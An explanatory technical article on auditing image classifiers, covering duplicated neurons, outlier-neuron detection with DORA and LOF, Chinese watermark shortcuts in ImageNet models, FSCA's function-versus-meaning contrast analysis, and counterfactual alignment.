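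Shared partners can therefore point to duplicates within a layer, provided the matches are strong. If neurons $a$ and $b$ in one network both match neuron $c$ in another, their own correlation is at least

$$r_{ac}\,r_{bc} - \sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}.$$

When both matches are 0.9, the correlation between $a$ and $b$ must be at least 0.62. When both are 0.7, the minimum is slightly below zero, so the two neurons may be uncorrelated.

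A neuron without a close match might still be predictable from several neurons in the other network. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second, predicted each neuron nearly as well as the whole layer did. Predictions for layers three to five were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues didn't know why. The networks may have learned different features there, or the fitting procedure may have failed to find good weights.

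More recently, Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, made a similar comparison between different kinds of network, using VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers (one a version of DINOv2). For each neuron in a late layer, they found the highest absolute correlation with any neuron in another network across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They also automatically scored how interpretable each neuron's responses are. Neurons with higher scores tended to have closer matches in all twelve comparisons (each of the four networks against each of the other three).

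Zhou and Klindt had predicted this from a mathematical model. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the best network for a classification task gives each underlying variable its own neuron. Two such networks would then contain the same neurons, differing only in order and scale. The result fits that prediction, but a simpler explanation is that interpretable neurons may respond to common, distinctive things that any network trained on photographs is likely to learn to detect.

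Each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another network doesn't show how much the neurons in a layer duplicate one another. If a layer had twenty copies of a stripe neuron and the other network had just one, all twenty would correlate highly with it. In Zhou and Klindt's model, a layer with more neurons than the task requires can have activity that the output weights ignore. Minimising classification error doesn't determine this activity, so the surplus could consist of copies, noise or features that the task doesn't need.

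### Is duplication waste?

If duplicates are useless, it should be possible to discourage them during training or merge them afterwards at little cost. DeCov, which Cogswell and colleagues introduced in 2015, discourages them by adding a penalty to the training error:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between neurons $i$ and $j$ over a batch of training pictures. Training then has to balance accurate predictions against correlated activations.

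Nanda and colleagues trained one ResNet50 with this penalty and eight with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Neither method made much difference to how many neurons they could discard. They suggest that this kind of redundancy may be inevitable in a wide enough layer.

The evidence is weaker for DeCov than for dropout, because DeCov was tested at only one penalty strength. DeCov also squares each covariance, so a single covariance of 0.5 adds as much to the penalty as 25 covariances of 0.1. It therefore acts most strongly on near-copies. But a neuron that correlates only weakly with each of many others can still be predictable from them together, as when it is the sum of 100 neurons.

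Similarity-based pruning removes duplicates after training. If neuron $j$ is an exact copy of neuron $i$, deleting $j$ and adding its outgoing weights to those of $i$ leaves the output unchanged. In the example with weights of 101 and −99, this restores the single weight of 2. If the copy is imperfect, with correlation $\rho$, $i$ alone can reproduce at most a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in $j$. The lost share is 2% at a correlation of 0.99, 19% at 0.9 and 75% at 0.5. Even a small loss can matter if the outgoing weights of $j$ are large.

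*Modeling Cognition by Pruning and Topography-Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Truong, 2026) describes a method that removes redundant channels while trying to preserve which pictures the network treats as similar. This aim is stricter than preserving accuracy, since a network can still assign the same labels after its representation of the pictures changes.

Truong also did the opposite of DeCov, arranging neurons in space and training networks so that neighbouring neurons had either similar activations or similar incoming weights. Both constraints made the networks more robust to disturbances in the images and to noise in the weights. The averaging argument would predict some of this robustness, because an error in one neuron matters less when its neighbours carry the same signal. But the constraints also changed what the networks represented, which could explain part of the benefit.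 Deliberately trained duplicates may also behave differently from those that arise on their own.

Whether two neurons count as duplicates also depends on how much their rare responses matter. Suppose two neurons respond identically to dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, but one responds 4 units more strongly whenever a picture has a watermark. If 0.1% of pictures have the watermark, the correlation between the neurons is still 0.99. Merging them would barely change average accuracy, but it could remove the only neuron in the layer that responds to the watermark.

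## Do neurons unlike the rest of their layer encode spurious features?

A neuron without near-duplicates may be the only one in its layer that responds to some unusual feature. In *DORA*, Bykov and colleagues hypothesise that some of these outlier neurons have learned spurious features, and suggest looking for such features among them. Most neurons in the later layers of an object classifier should respond to things that help to recognise objects, such as fur, wheels or windows. A watermark is unrelated to that task, so a neuron that detects watermarks should respond differently from most of its layer. The hypothesis allows for harmless outliers and for spurious features that don't produce outliers.

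### Finding the outliers

Bykov and colleagues measure the distances between all the neurons in a layer and then apply Local Outlier Factor (LOF), a general-purpose method from 2000. LOF compares how crowded a neuron's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are.

1. Find each neuron's $k$ nearest neighbours. For ResNet18, Bykov and colleagues used 20.
2. Average the neuron's distances to those neighbours. If the distance to neighbour $j$ is smaller than $j$'s distance to its own $k$th neighbour, use the larger number instead, so that a few tiny distances don't dominate.
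3. Divide one by this average to get the density $\delta_i$ around neuron $i$.
4. Compare the neighbours' densities with the neuron's own:

$$\text{LOF}_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \text{ near } i} \frac{\delta_j}{\delta_i}$$

5. Flag the neurons with the highest scores. The user decides what share of the layer to flag.

If a neuron is 0.6 from each of its 20 nearest neighbours, and those neighbours are 0.3 from theirs, the neuron's score is 2. If the neighbours were also 0.6 from their own nearest neighbours, the neuron's score would be 1, which is normal, even though it would be no closer to its neighbours than before.

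The last step always flags a set share of neurons as outliers. With the share set at 1%, it flags five or six neurons in a layer of 512, whether or not the network has learned anything spurious.

### A test with handwritten digits

Bykov and colleagues tried the idea on a network in which they knew what was foreign. They trained a ResNet18 on a mixture of Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and MNIST (white handwritten digits on black). The network had 210 class outputs, of which ten were for digits. They computed the distances between the outputs in several ways, and gave each table of distances to five outlier detectors:

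- Angle-based detection compares the directions from one point to pairs of others, which vary little if the point is remote.
- Feature bagging combines the scores from many runs on random parts of the data.
- Isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest.
- LOF compares densities, as above.
- One-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the points.

The AUC in this test is the probability that a detector gives a random digit output a higher outlier score than a random photograph output, so guessing would give 0.5.

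| Distance | Angle-based | Feature bagging | Isolation forest | LOF | One-class SVM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| EA, pairwise | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| EA, layer-wise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic EA, pairwise | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
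| Synthetic EA, layer-wise | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

On average, the pairwise Extreme-Activation (EA) distance did best. But the average depends on which five detectors were tested, and an auditor would normally use only one. Across detectors, the layer-wise EA distance scored from 0.67 to 1.00. Its lowest score came with one-class SVM, the detector with which Pearson distance scored perfectly. Bykov and colleagues could tell which combinations worked because they knew where the digits were, but an auditor looking for an unknown feature can't check the results this way.

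LOF, the detector they chose for their audits, did little better than chance with Pearson distance. For ResNet18 they paired it with the layer-wise synthetic distance, and that combination scored 0.87 here. At that score, about 26 of the 200 photograph outputs rank above a typical digit output. Someone who inspected only the top 1% (two outputs) could easily see no digits.

LOF may have performed poorly because the digits resemble one another. Suppose a layer contains $m$ foreign neurons that are 0.1 apart and 0.6 from everything else, while every ordinary neuron is 0.3 from its 20 nearest neighbours. With $k=20$ and $m \le 20$, each foreign neuron scores $(41-m)/20$. A single foreign neuron therefore scores 2, while ten score 1.55 each. Once there are 21, each has 20 close neighbours and scores 1, like any ordinary neuron. This can't be the whole explanation, since LOF found the digits perfectly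 with the pairwise synthetic distance.

The digits were also unusually easy to detect, because nothing in Tiny ImageNet looks like a white numeral on a black background, whereas a watermark sits on top of an ordinary photograph. And the digit outputs were not spurious, since they responded to exactly what the network had to recognise. The test therefore measures how well the detectors find foreign features, but does not show whether foreign features in real networks tend to be spurious.

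### Watermarks in ImageNet

The main spurious feature in the audits got into ImageNet by accident. Many training photographs in the "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that the characters are the names of carton factories or of people to contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has the watermark, and ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of all validation photographs.

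To measure reliance on watermarks, Li and colleagues added a transparent Chinese watermark to every validation photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the models they tested lost 10.7 percentage points on average. ResNet-50 also became 40 points more accurate on cartons, which damage to the pictures can't explain. But the probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points on average across all the photographs, so many of the new errors must have gone to other classes. Some of those classes may also be linked to watermarks, and in some pictures the watermark may have obscured the object.

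Larger models with more training data did better, but all were affected. Versions of CLIP lost 3.6 to 4.9 points of accuracy, while their accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, the public dataset used to train two of those versions.

Classes other than "carton" are also affected. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested 20 ImageNet networks on 998 photographs, with and without seven random characters at a random position. For each neuron, they calculated the probability (AUC) that it responds more strongly to a random watermarked photograph than to a random unmarked one. The outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" were also sensitive to Chinese characters, which fits the watermark that the "broom" and "safe" outputs of ResNet18 share. When the added characters were Latin, Hindi or numerals, the most sensitive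 outputs were for things that normally have writing on them, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

Researchers found the carton problem before anyone looked for outlier neurons. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), they used SpRAy, which clusters the heat maps of many pictures, and discovered that VGG16 was using the watermarks. Analysing heat maps together can therefore uncover an unsuspected feature. In *DORA*, Bykov and colleagues object that SpRAy needs a lot of human supervision and may miss a mark whose shape and position vary.

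### Audits of four networks

Bykov and colleagues then looked for outlier neurons in four trained networks, in the layer that people commonly reuse for new tasks. They generated synthetic images for every neuron, computed EA distances from them and applied LOF. Finally, they examined the images of the neurons that LOF flagged.

| Network | Neurons in layer | Share flagged | Neurons flagged | What Bykov and colleagues recognised |
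|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 1% | 6 | Chinese characters (1 neuron) |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 1% | 13 | Chinese characters (4 neurons) |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 1% | 10 | Chinese characters (1 neuron) |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.25% | 6 | White images or backgrounds (1 neuron) |

They describe the ResNet18 outliers as "five" but list six. The synthetic images for one of them, neuron 154, contained patterns like Chinese characters. To check whether the neuron detected such characters, they made the watermarked test images that they later reused in *Mark My Words*. The watermarks used random characters, so a neuron that had learned one particular word or phrase would not do well. Neuron 154 had an AUC of 0.94, the highest in its layer. If activations followed a bell curve, this would mean that the watermark raised the neuron's activation by about 2.2 standard deviations.

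This is good evidence that LOF's result was not just chance, because six neurons drawn at random from 512 would include the best watermark detector only about 1% of the time.

Bykov and colleagues describe a cluster of seven neurons, made up of neuron 154 and its closest neighbours, that are all sensitive to Chinese characters. LOF had flagged only neuron 154, so an auditor who stopped at the list of outliers would have missed the other six. The list works better as a set of starting points, where the auditor finds one suspicious neuron and then checks its neighbours. In MobileNetV2, a map of the layer also showed a cluster of watermark-sensitive neurons that included three of the outliers.

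The neighbours may not be the only neurons sensitive to watermarks. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues scored each neuron by its AUC or one minus its AUC, whichever was larger, so neurons that watermarks suppress could also score highly. They found several neurons above 0.95 in the same layer of ResNet18. Watermarks may suppress these neurons, which would explain why neuron 154 had the highest AUC in the earlier test. The difference may instead come from a new set of random characters.

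In DenseNet121, the outlier that detected Chinese characters was neuron 768. Bykov and colleagues then raised the share of neurons flagged as outliers to 3.5%, or 35 neurons. This revealed a second text detector, neuron 427, which responds to Latin letters with an AUC of 0.84. Three of its neighbours also detected text well. There is no obvious point at which to stop flagging more neurons, and each one adds images for a person to inspect.

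The CLIP audit was the least conclusive. The strongest outlier responded to white images and backgrounds, which is odd for a late layer but could help the network recognise product photographs or drawings. The other five seemed to respond to rare but natural things, and Bykov and colleagues couldn't say what made them anomalous. Across the four networks, they linked 7 of the 35 neurons flagged at the initial settings to text or white backgrounds. Some of the other 28 may respond to spurious features that nobody recognised.

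### After fine-tuning

People usually make a large classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a model trained on ImageNet and continuing its training on their own pictures. To see whether the text detectors would remain after fine-tuning, Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet121 on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, letting all the weights change. Neuron 427's AUC for Latin text fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Neuron 768 still detected Chinese characters, and both neurons were still outliers.

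Detectors for Latin letters could have survived because they remained useful on X-rays, which often carry printed letters and hospital tags. That explanation is less likely for Chinese characters. Alternatively, fine-tuning may leave most neurons largely unchanged, in which case the text detectors are not unusual. Comparing them with ordinary neurons, such as those for fur or wheels, would help settle this.

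Bykov and colleagues' result means that a hospital's fine-tuned model can retain a watermark detector learned from photographs the hospital never used. It doesn't show that text on an X-ray changes a diagnosis, because they tested the fine-tuned neurons on ImageNet photographs with text added. *Mark My Words* suggests leaving out the most sensitive neurons when training a new last layer. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) says it is still unclear how to deal with such features when fine-tuning a pretrained model.

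### Outliers that are not spurious

It can be hard to tell whether an outlier neuron encodes a spurious feature. Neuron 427 in DenseNet121 detects Latin text, which would help the network recognise ImageNet's web site and book jacket classes. *Mark My Words* treats sensitivity to Chinese characters as undesirable, but says that sensitivity to other kinds of text isn't necessarily so. Neuron 427 may be useful for some classes and cause errors in others.

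A neuron can also look like an outlier because of its scale, since the synthetic EA distance uses raw activations. For example, if each neuron in a layer of 512 has an activation of 5 on its own synthetic images and 1 on the other neurons' images, the layer-wise distance between any two neurons is 0.12. Multiplying one neuron's activations by eight doesn't change which images it responds to, but it raises that neuron's distance from the others to 0.36, while the others remain 0.12 apart.

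Other neurons may be unusual because of their role inside the network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a small set of neurons in vision transformers that control where "outliers" appear. In that paper, the word refers to image patches with extremely large activations, not to unusual neurons. Changing those neurons in experiments moved the outliers to arbitrary patches. Such a neuron might be far from the rest of its layer under a functional distance without detecting anything a person would recognise in a photograph.

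### Spurious features without outliers

Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes spurious neurons are rare. If many neurons in a layer respond to a watermark, those neurons are no longer unusual. This happens in practice, as they found in *Mark My Words*, where as many as 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. LOF can miss even a much smaller group, as the example with 21 foreign neurons shows. Redundancy makes this more likely, because a wide layer may contain enough near-copies of a watermark detector to give each one many close neighbours.

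Many spurious features also resemble legitimate ones. A neuron that responds to snow probably has close neighbours that respond to ice, mountains or skis, and a neuron for hands may sit near others for faces and clothing. Neither would stand out, even if the snow neuron raised the score for huskies and the hand neuron raised the score for tench, a fish that ImageNet mostly shows in fishermen's hands. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) points out that some artifacts in medical images are slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners, and that a network may represent the colours of a skin lesion together with natural variation in skin tone. In such cases, there may be no separate neuron for an auditor to find.

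The snow neuron is useful for recognising a ski slope but misleading for recognising a husky. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the class as well as the neuron, and the distance between neurons contains no information about what a class is supposed to mean. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a broader result that it is impossible in general to identify which feature is a shortcut without additional information. Different causal processes can produce exactly the same training images but differ in which feature remains reliable elsewhere. If huskies always stand on snow in the photographs, for example, the images and labels alone can't show whether "husky" means the dog, the snow or both. DORA avoids this problem by assuming that a neuron unlike the rest of its layer probably encodes a feature irrelevant to the task, which is reasonable for watermarks but much less so for backgrounds.

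### From detection to reliance

An AUC of 0.94 shows that neuron 154 detects Chinese characters, but not that any class score depends on it. A low AUC wouldn't rule out an effect on class scores either. If a watermark raised a neuron's activation by half a standard deviation on every picture, the AUC would be only about 0.64, because the activation varies much more from picture to picture. The watermark could still change many predictions through that neuron if the neuron's weight were large enough.

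Bykov and colleagues found some evidence connecting the neurons to the outputs. When they gave ResNet18 the synthetic images they had made for the cluster around neuron 154, the network often classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Synthetic images for the outputs they selected from this list also contained patterns resembling Chinese characters. *Mark My Words* later found that three of these classes besides "carton" are sensitive to real pictures with added characters. But a synthetic image can contain more than one feature, so the network may have responded to something other than the character-like patterns.

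Li and colleagues measured how much each network as a whole relied on the watermark, by changing only the watermark and recording the predictions. This doesn't show how much of ResNet-50's lost accuracy was due to the watermark's effect on any particular neuron. Measuring that would require adding the watermark while holding the suspect neurons at their normal activations, then checking how much of the lost accuracy returned.

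### Audits since 2025

Pahde and colleagues use outliers as the first step of a longer procedure for medical classifiers. In some collections of skin cancer images, for example, coloured band-aids appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a classifier may learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is benign. The procedure shows outlying pictures and concepts to developers and medical experts, who decide which are spurious. Medical expertise is needed because some features, such as a dermatologist's pen mark, have a medical meaning but don't affect whether the lesion is cancerous.

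They are wary of relying on single neurons, which may be redundant or polysemantic. Instead, they use a few pictures with the artifact to find a direction $h$, which assigns a weight to each neuron in the layer, and give every other picture the score

$$s(x) = \sum_j h_j\,a_j(x),$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$. People check the pictures with the highest scores and correct the labels, and the program then computes a better direction. A single outlier neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A direction can also combine a whole cluster, such as the seven watermark neurons in ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues report that the full procedure found and reduced spurious behaviour in convolutional networks and vision transformers on four medical datasets. Because it includes expert review and repeated labelling, the result can't be credited to outlier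 detection alone.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* compares neurons with lists of concepts instead of with the rest of their layer. An auditor lists the concepts that a model should use and the spurious ones it might have learned. The method compares each neuron's top images with both lists, and labels a neuron "unexpected" if it matches neither. GoogLeNet's 285 watermark-sensitive outputs would not be a problem for this comparison, because it doesn't depend on how many other neurons respond in the same way. The method also calculates how much each neuron contributes to individual predictions, so an auditor can begin with the unexpected neurons that the model uses most. But the result depends on the lists. If the auditor includes "text" among the valid concepts because web sites and book jackets contain it, a watermark detector could pass as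 valid.

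## Can unexpected similarity between class outputs reveal a spurious correlation?

Class outputs have names, so an auditor can look for pairs, such as ResNet18's "broom" and "safe", whose responses are more similar than their meanings. In 2023, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne introduced Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis (FSCA), which ranks every pair of classes by this mismatch.

### Ranking the mismatches

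FSCA needs a table of functional distances and a table of semantic distances. For the first, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne used the Extreme-Activation (EA) distance, which compares two outputs' responses to each other's top-activating images. They took ten top images per output, each from a block of 5,000 photographs. For the second, they used the Wu–Palmer distance, which depends on how deep two concepts and their nearest shared category lie in the WordNet hierarchy. If $l(w)$ is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy down to concept $w$, and $a$ is the most specific category that contains both $w_i$ and $w_j$, the distance is

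$$d_{WP}(i,j) = 1 - \frac{2\,l(a)}{l(w_i)+l(w_j)}.$$

Suppose, using made-up depths, that "husky" and "malamute" are both ten steps down and share a category of working dogs nine steps down. Their distance is $1 - 18/20 = 0.1$. If "dogsled" is eight steps down and shares only a broad category two steps down with "husky", the distance between them is $1 - 4/18 \approx 0.78$. A step between specific categories adds less distance than a step between general ones. Two concepts one step below a shared category are 0.1 apart if that category is nine steps down, but 0.33 apart if it is two steps down.

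The two distances have different scales, so FSCA converts each to a percentile before subtracting. The percentile $P$ is the share of all distances in the same table that are no larger. The contrast score of a pair is

$$c(i,j) = P_{\text{semantic}}(i,j) - P_{\text{functional}}(i,j),$$

which lies between −1 and 1. A pair with a functional percentile of 0.01 and a semantic percentile of 0.9 scores 0.89. The auditor sorts the pairs by score and inspects them from the top.

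A pair of outputs can score highly even if the two are hardly related. For example, a functional percentile of 0.3 and a semantic percentile of 1 give a score of 0.7, but outputs at the 30th functional percentile may have almost nothing in common. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne therefore kept only the functionally closest pairs before sorting. When they kept the closest 1%, the functional percentile could change a score by at most 0.01, so the order depended almost entirely on WordNet.

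The best-known example, "diaper" and "rocking chair" in the network DenseNet-161, has a contrast score of 0.35. Its functional percentile is at most 0.01, so its semantic percentile must be between 0.35 and 0.36. Nearly two thirds of all class pairs are therefore further apart in WordNet. That is plausible because diapers and rocking chairs are both human-made objects, while many of the other pairs combine an object with an animal.

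The diaper pair stands out only in comparison with other functionally close pairs, most of which have similar meanings. About 4,000 pairs pass the 1% filter, and Bykov, Kopf and Höhne reviewed the 1,000 with the highest contrast. If the diaper pair, with a contrast of 0.35, was among those, at least three quarters of the filtered pairs had a contrast no higher than that.

### A test with known watermarks

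To check whether high contrast goes with spurious correlations, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne needed pairs of class outputs with a known spurious correlation, so they used the Chinese watermarks in ImageNet. In GoogLeNet, 21 class outputs distinguished watermarked photographs from unmarked ones with an AUC above 0.9, and in DenseNet-161, 22 did. These outputs form 210 and 231 pairs, out of 499,500 in each network.

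The watermark pairs had higher contrast scores than the rest, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. However, the significance test assumes that the pairs are independent, but all 210 of GoogLeNet's watermark pairs come from the same 21 outputs. A more useful measure is how many watermark pairs an auditor would come across. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne kept the functionally closest 2.5% of pairs and sorted them by contrast. The top 10,000 contained 52 of GoogLeNet's 210 watermark pairs and 42 of DenseNet-161's 231. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would be expected to contain only four or five.

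Most of that improvement comes from the filter. The percentiles include each output's distance to itself, which is zero, so 1,000 of the 12,512 distances in the lowest 2.5% aren't pairs at all. That leaves about 11,500 pairs. Someone who reviews 10,000 of them sees nearly everything that passed the filter, whatever the order. The contrast ranking can only show its worth higher up the list:

| Network | Pairs reviewed | Expected from random pairs | Expected if the first 10,000 were shuffled | Found |
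|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 1,000 | 0.4 | 5 | 8 |
| GoogLeNet | 5,000 | 2 | 26 | 38 |
| GoogLeNet | 10,000 | 4 | 52 | 52 |
| DenseNet-161 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 5,000 | 2 | 21 | 32 |
| DenseNet-161 | 10,000 | 5 | 42 | 42 |

The first 5,000 pairs in the ranking included about one and a half times as many watermark pairs as a shuffled list would. In the first 1,000, where an auditor would start, the ranking did slightly better than shuffling for GoogLeNet and worse for DenseNet-161. This is probably because cartons, brooms, aprons, monitors and safes are all human-made objects, so they are only moderately far apart in WordNet. Pairs that combine an animal with an object rank ahead of them, even if the resemblance is natural. For example, the "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle" outputs in DenseNet-161 both respond to black-and-white patterns.

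At least three quarters of the known pairs were missing from the first 10,000, possibly because the two parts of the test used different pictures. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne identified the sensitive outputs by adding watermarks to photographs, but calculated the EA distances from ordinary photographs. Two outputs may both respond to an added watermark even though their ten top images show only brooms and safes.

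But an auditor needs to recognise the watermark in only one of the 210 pairs. They can then add it to other pictures and test every output directly, so having eight of those pairs in the first 1,000 might be enough. The count may also be too strict. *Mark My Words* found far more than 21 watermark-sensitive outputs in GoogLeNet, so some of the pairs near the top that were counted as ordinary may share the watermark too.

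### A thousand pairs in three hours

Bykov, Kopf and Höhne then examined the 1,000 DenseNet-161 pairs that had the highest contrast among the functionally closest 1%. The work took about three hours, or 11 seconds a pair. They attributed just under half of the pairs to causes they call unintended:

| Shared cause | Share of pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that appear together | 32% | plate and Dungeness crab; bee and cardoon (a flower); hay and harvester |
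| Background | 12.3% | snow for snowmobile, ski and shovel; savannah for zebra, impala and bustard |
| Unnatural shared factor | 2.6% | Chinese watermarks for safe, apron, carton and swab |

Many of the other pairs are classes that look alike. The outputs for geysers, volcanoes, cannons and steam locomotives all respond to plumes of smoke or steam, and mailboxes resemble birdhouses. Such pairs take an auditor time to check, but they aren't faults in the network.

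The review found watermark classes even though the earlier test had found no known DenseNet-161 pairs in its first 1,000. The stricter filter probably explains the difference. It leaves fewer pairs, so the first 1,000 extend further down the contrast ranking, where pairs of human-made objects are more common.

Two class outputs can be similar without a spurious correlation, so the 32% does not measure how often spurious correlations occur. A photograph of a bee on a cardoon shows both, but ImageNet allows only one label, so high scores for both classes may be correct. A high bee score for a cardoon with no bee on it would be an error. In other cases the labels are wrong. The "tiger cat" class, meant for striped domestic cats, includes photographs of tigers, so the "tiger cat" and "tiger" outputs can be expected to respond alike.

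The percentages can also count one problem many times, because they count pairs. Five savannah animals that share a background, for example, form ten pairs. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne warn that a single cause rarely explains a whole relation. They reviewed only pairs with high contrast, so nobody knows whether 1,000 functionally close pairs with low contrast would have shown fewer unintended causes. Comparing the two groups would be the most direct test of whether WordNet adds anything to the functional distance.

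### The child and the fisherman

The strongest argument for FSCA is that it led to spurious correlations that Bykov, Kopf and Höhne hadn't been looking for. The "diaper" output was functionally close to "rocking chair", "crib", "cradle", "hamper", "band-aid" and "bath towel". Small children wear diapers, and the top images suggested that the other outputs responded to children as well. The training photographs support this, since many in the "rocking chair" class show a child in the chair, usually without a visible diaper. ImageNet has no class for children, so a child is never the correct label, and the network can use one as evidence for objects that often appear nearby.

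To check, they pasted a picture of a child onto a picture of a chair, and DenseNet-161's prediction shifted towards "rocking chair". Since the chair stayed the same, this is evidence that the model relies on the child. But it comes from a handful of edited pictures, and a pasted child also covers part of the scene and adds unnatural edges. A fuller test would paste in a dog or a suitcase of the same size for comparison, and count the changes over many photographs. Li and colleagues came closer to this when they tested watermarks by adding one to every validation photograph.

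The second discovery began with the "reel" output (fishing reels), which was close to the outputs for two fish, coho and barracouta. The top images for all three included fishermen, often with water behind them. The network confidently predicted a fish when given a photograph of a fisherman without any fish. Others had already found that networks recognise tench by the fingers holding them. The dependence here seems broader, because no fingers are visible in one of the examples.

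The fisherman photograph resembles the demanding test that Neuhaus and colleagues used, in which the spurious feature has to trigger the class without the object. It is weaker in that ImageNet has no class for fishermen, so the network had to choose something else, and a fish is not an absurd guess for a man in waders. This explains the choice of class better than it explains the high confidence. Comparing the "coho" score on many pictures of fishermen with the score on similar pictures of hikers or rowers would show how much the fisherman contributes.

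### Do better classifiers have less related outputs?

Bykov, Kopf and Höhne also compared 78 ImageNet classifiers from a public library. For each one they calculated the EA distances between all its outputs and measured how far the table was from an ideal in which every two outputs are unrelated, or about 0.71 apart:

$$R = \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j}\left(d_{EA}(i,j) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2}$$

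More accurate networks tended to have a lower $R$. This is only weak evidence that they have fewer spurious correlations, because $R$ counts every relation between outputs, and natural relations far outnumber spurious ones. If a typical pair is 0.1 away from the ideal and a watermark brings 210 pairs down to a distance of 0.1, removing the effect of the watermark would lower $R$ by less than 1%, so a network could easily have a low $R$ and a serious watermark problem.

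There are several other possible explanations for the trend. One is that more accurate networks may have features that are more specific to one class. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* gives an example from two versions of ResNet50. The ordinary version used one mop-like feature for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat. The more accurate version, which was trained for longer, learned a separate feature for the dog. That change would make the two outputs less related, even though their original similarity came from a real visual resemblance.

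Training methods could also produce the trend. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network to give all the wrong classes equal probability, so a husky photograph tends to raise the malamute score less. If the more accurate networks were trained with such methods more often, that would make their outputs less related. The 78 networks also include several sizes of the same architectures, so they provide fewer than 78 independent comparisons. It would help to calculate $R$ only for classes far apart in WordNet, and to compare networks trained with the same method.

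### Agreement as a test, disagreement as a signal

*DORA* (Bykov et al.) validated EA distance partly by its agreement with human categories, whereas FSCA uses the same distance to look for cases where it departs from them.

The two uses are compatible up to a point. An auditor can learn from mismatches between function and meaning only if the two are related but don't always match. Pairwise EA distance reached a correlation of about 0.45 on ImageNet, so one distance accounts for only about 20% of the variance in the other. Spurious pairs are far too rare to explain the remaining 80%, so most mismatches probably come from natural resemblance, the crudeness of WordNet as a guide to appearance, or noise in the top images.

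The watermark test could measure how well a distance finds spurious pairs, which agreement with WordNet can't. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne ran FSCA only with pairwise EA distance, but it works with any functional distance, so one could also run it with Pearson distance and count the known pairs each distance finds.

The choice of semantic distance matters as much, because it must not contain the correlation that the auditor is looking for. Word2Vec would probably put "diaper" near "crib" and "reel" near "coho", because people write about them together, and the mismatch would shrink or disappear. WordNet sorts concepts by what they are, so it places a coho, which is a fish, far from a reel, which is a piece of equipment, however often they appear together. But WordNet doesn't capture visual similarity, which Bykov, Kopf and Höhne regard as the method's main limitation.

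### Changing the picture

Two class outputs may respond similarly to the same photographs because they use the same feature, or because they use different features that tend to occur together. With FSCA, a person has to guess which. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023; journal version 2025) addresses this by changing a picture until one classifier's score falls, then checking whether another classifier's score falls too.

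The method relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers $z_0$ and rebuilds the picture from them using a decoder $D$.

1. Choose a base classifier $f_b$, such as one for smiling, and calculate how a small change in each number in the list would affect its score.
2. Shift the numbers in the direction that lowers the score:

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

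3. Increase $\lambda$ until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again.
4. Give the original and changed pictures, both rebuilt by the autoencoder, to a second classifier $f_1$, and calculate the relative change:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{change in the score from } f_1}{\text{change in the score from } f_b}$$

If the smiling score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the open-mouth score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.5. A value near 0 means that the second classifier's score barely changed, and a negative value means that it rose. The autoencoder keeps the changed picture realistic. Without it, the same procedure could produce an adversarial example.

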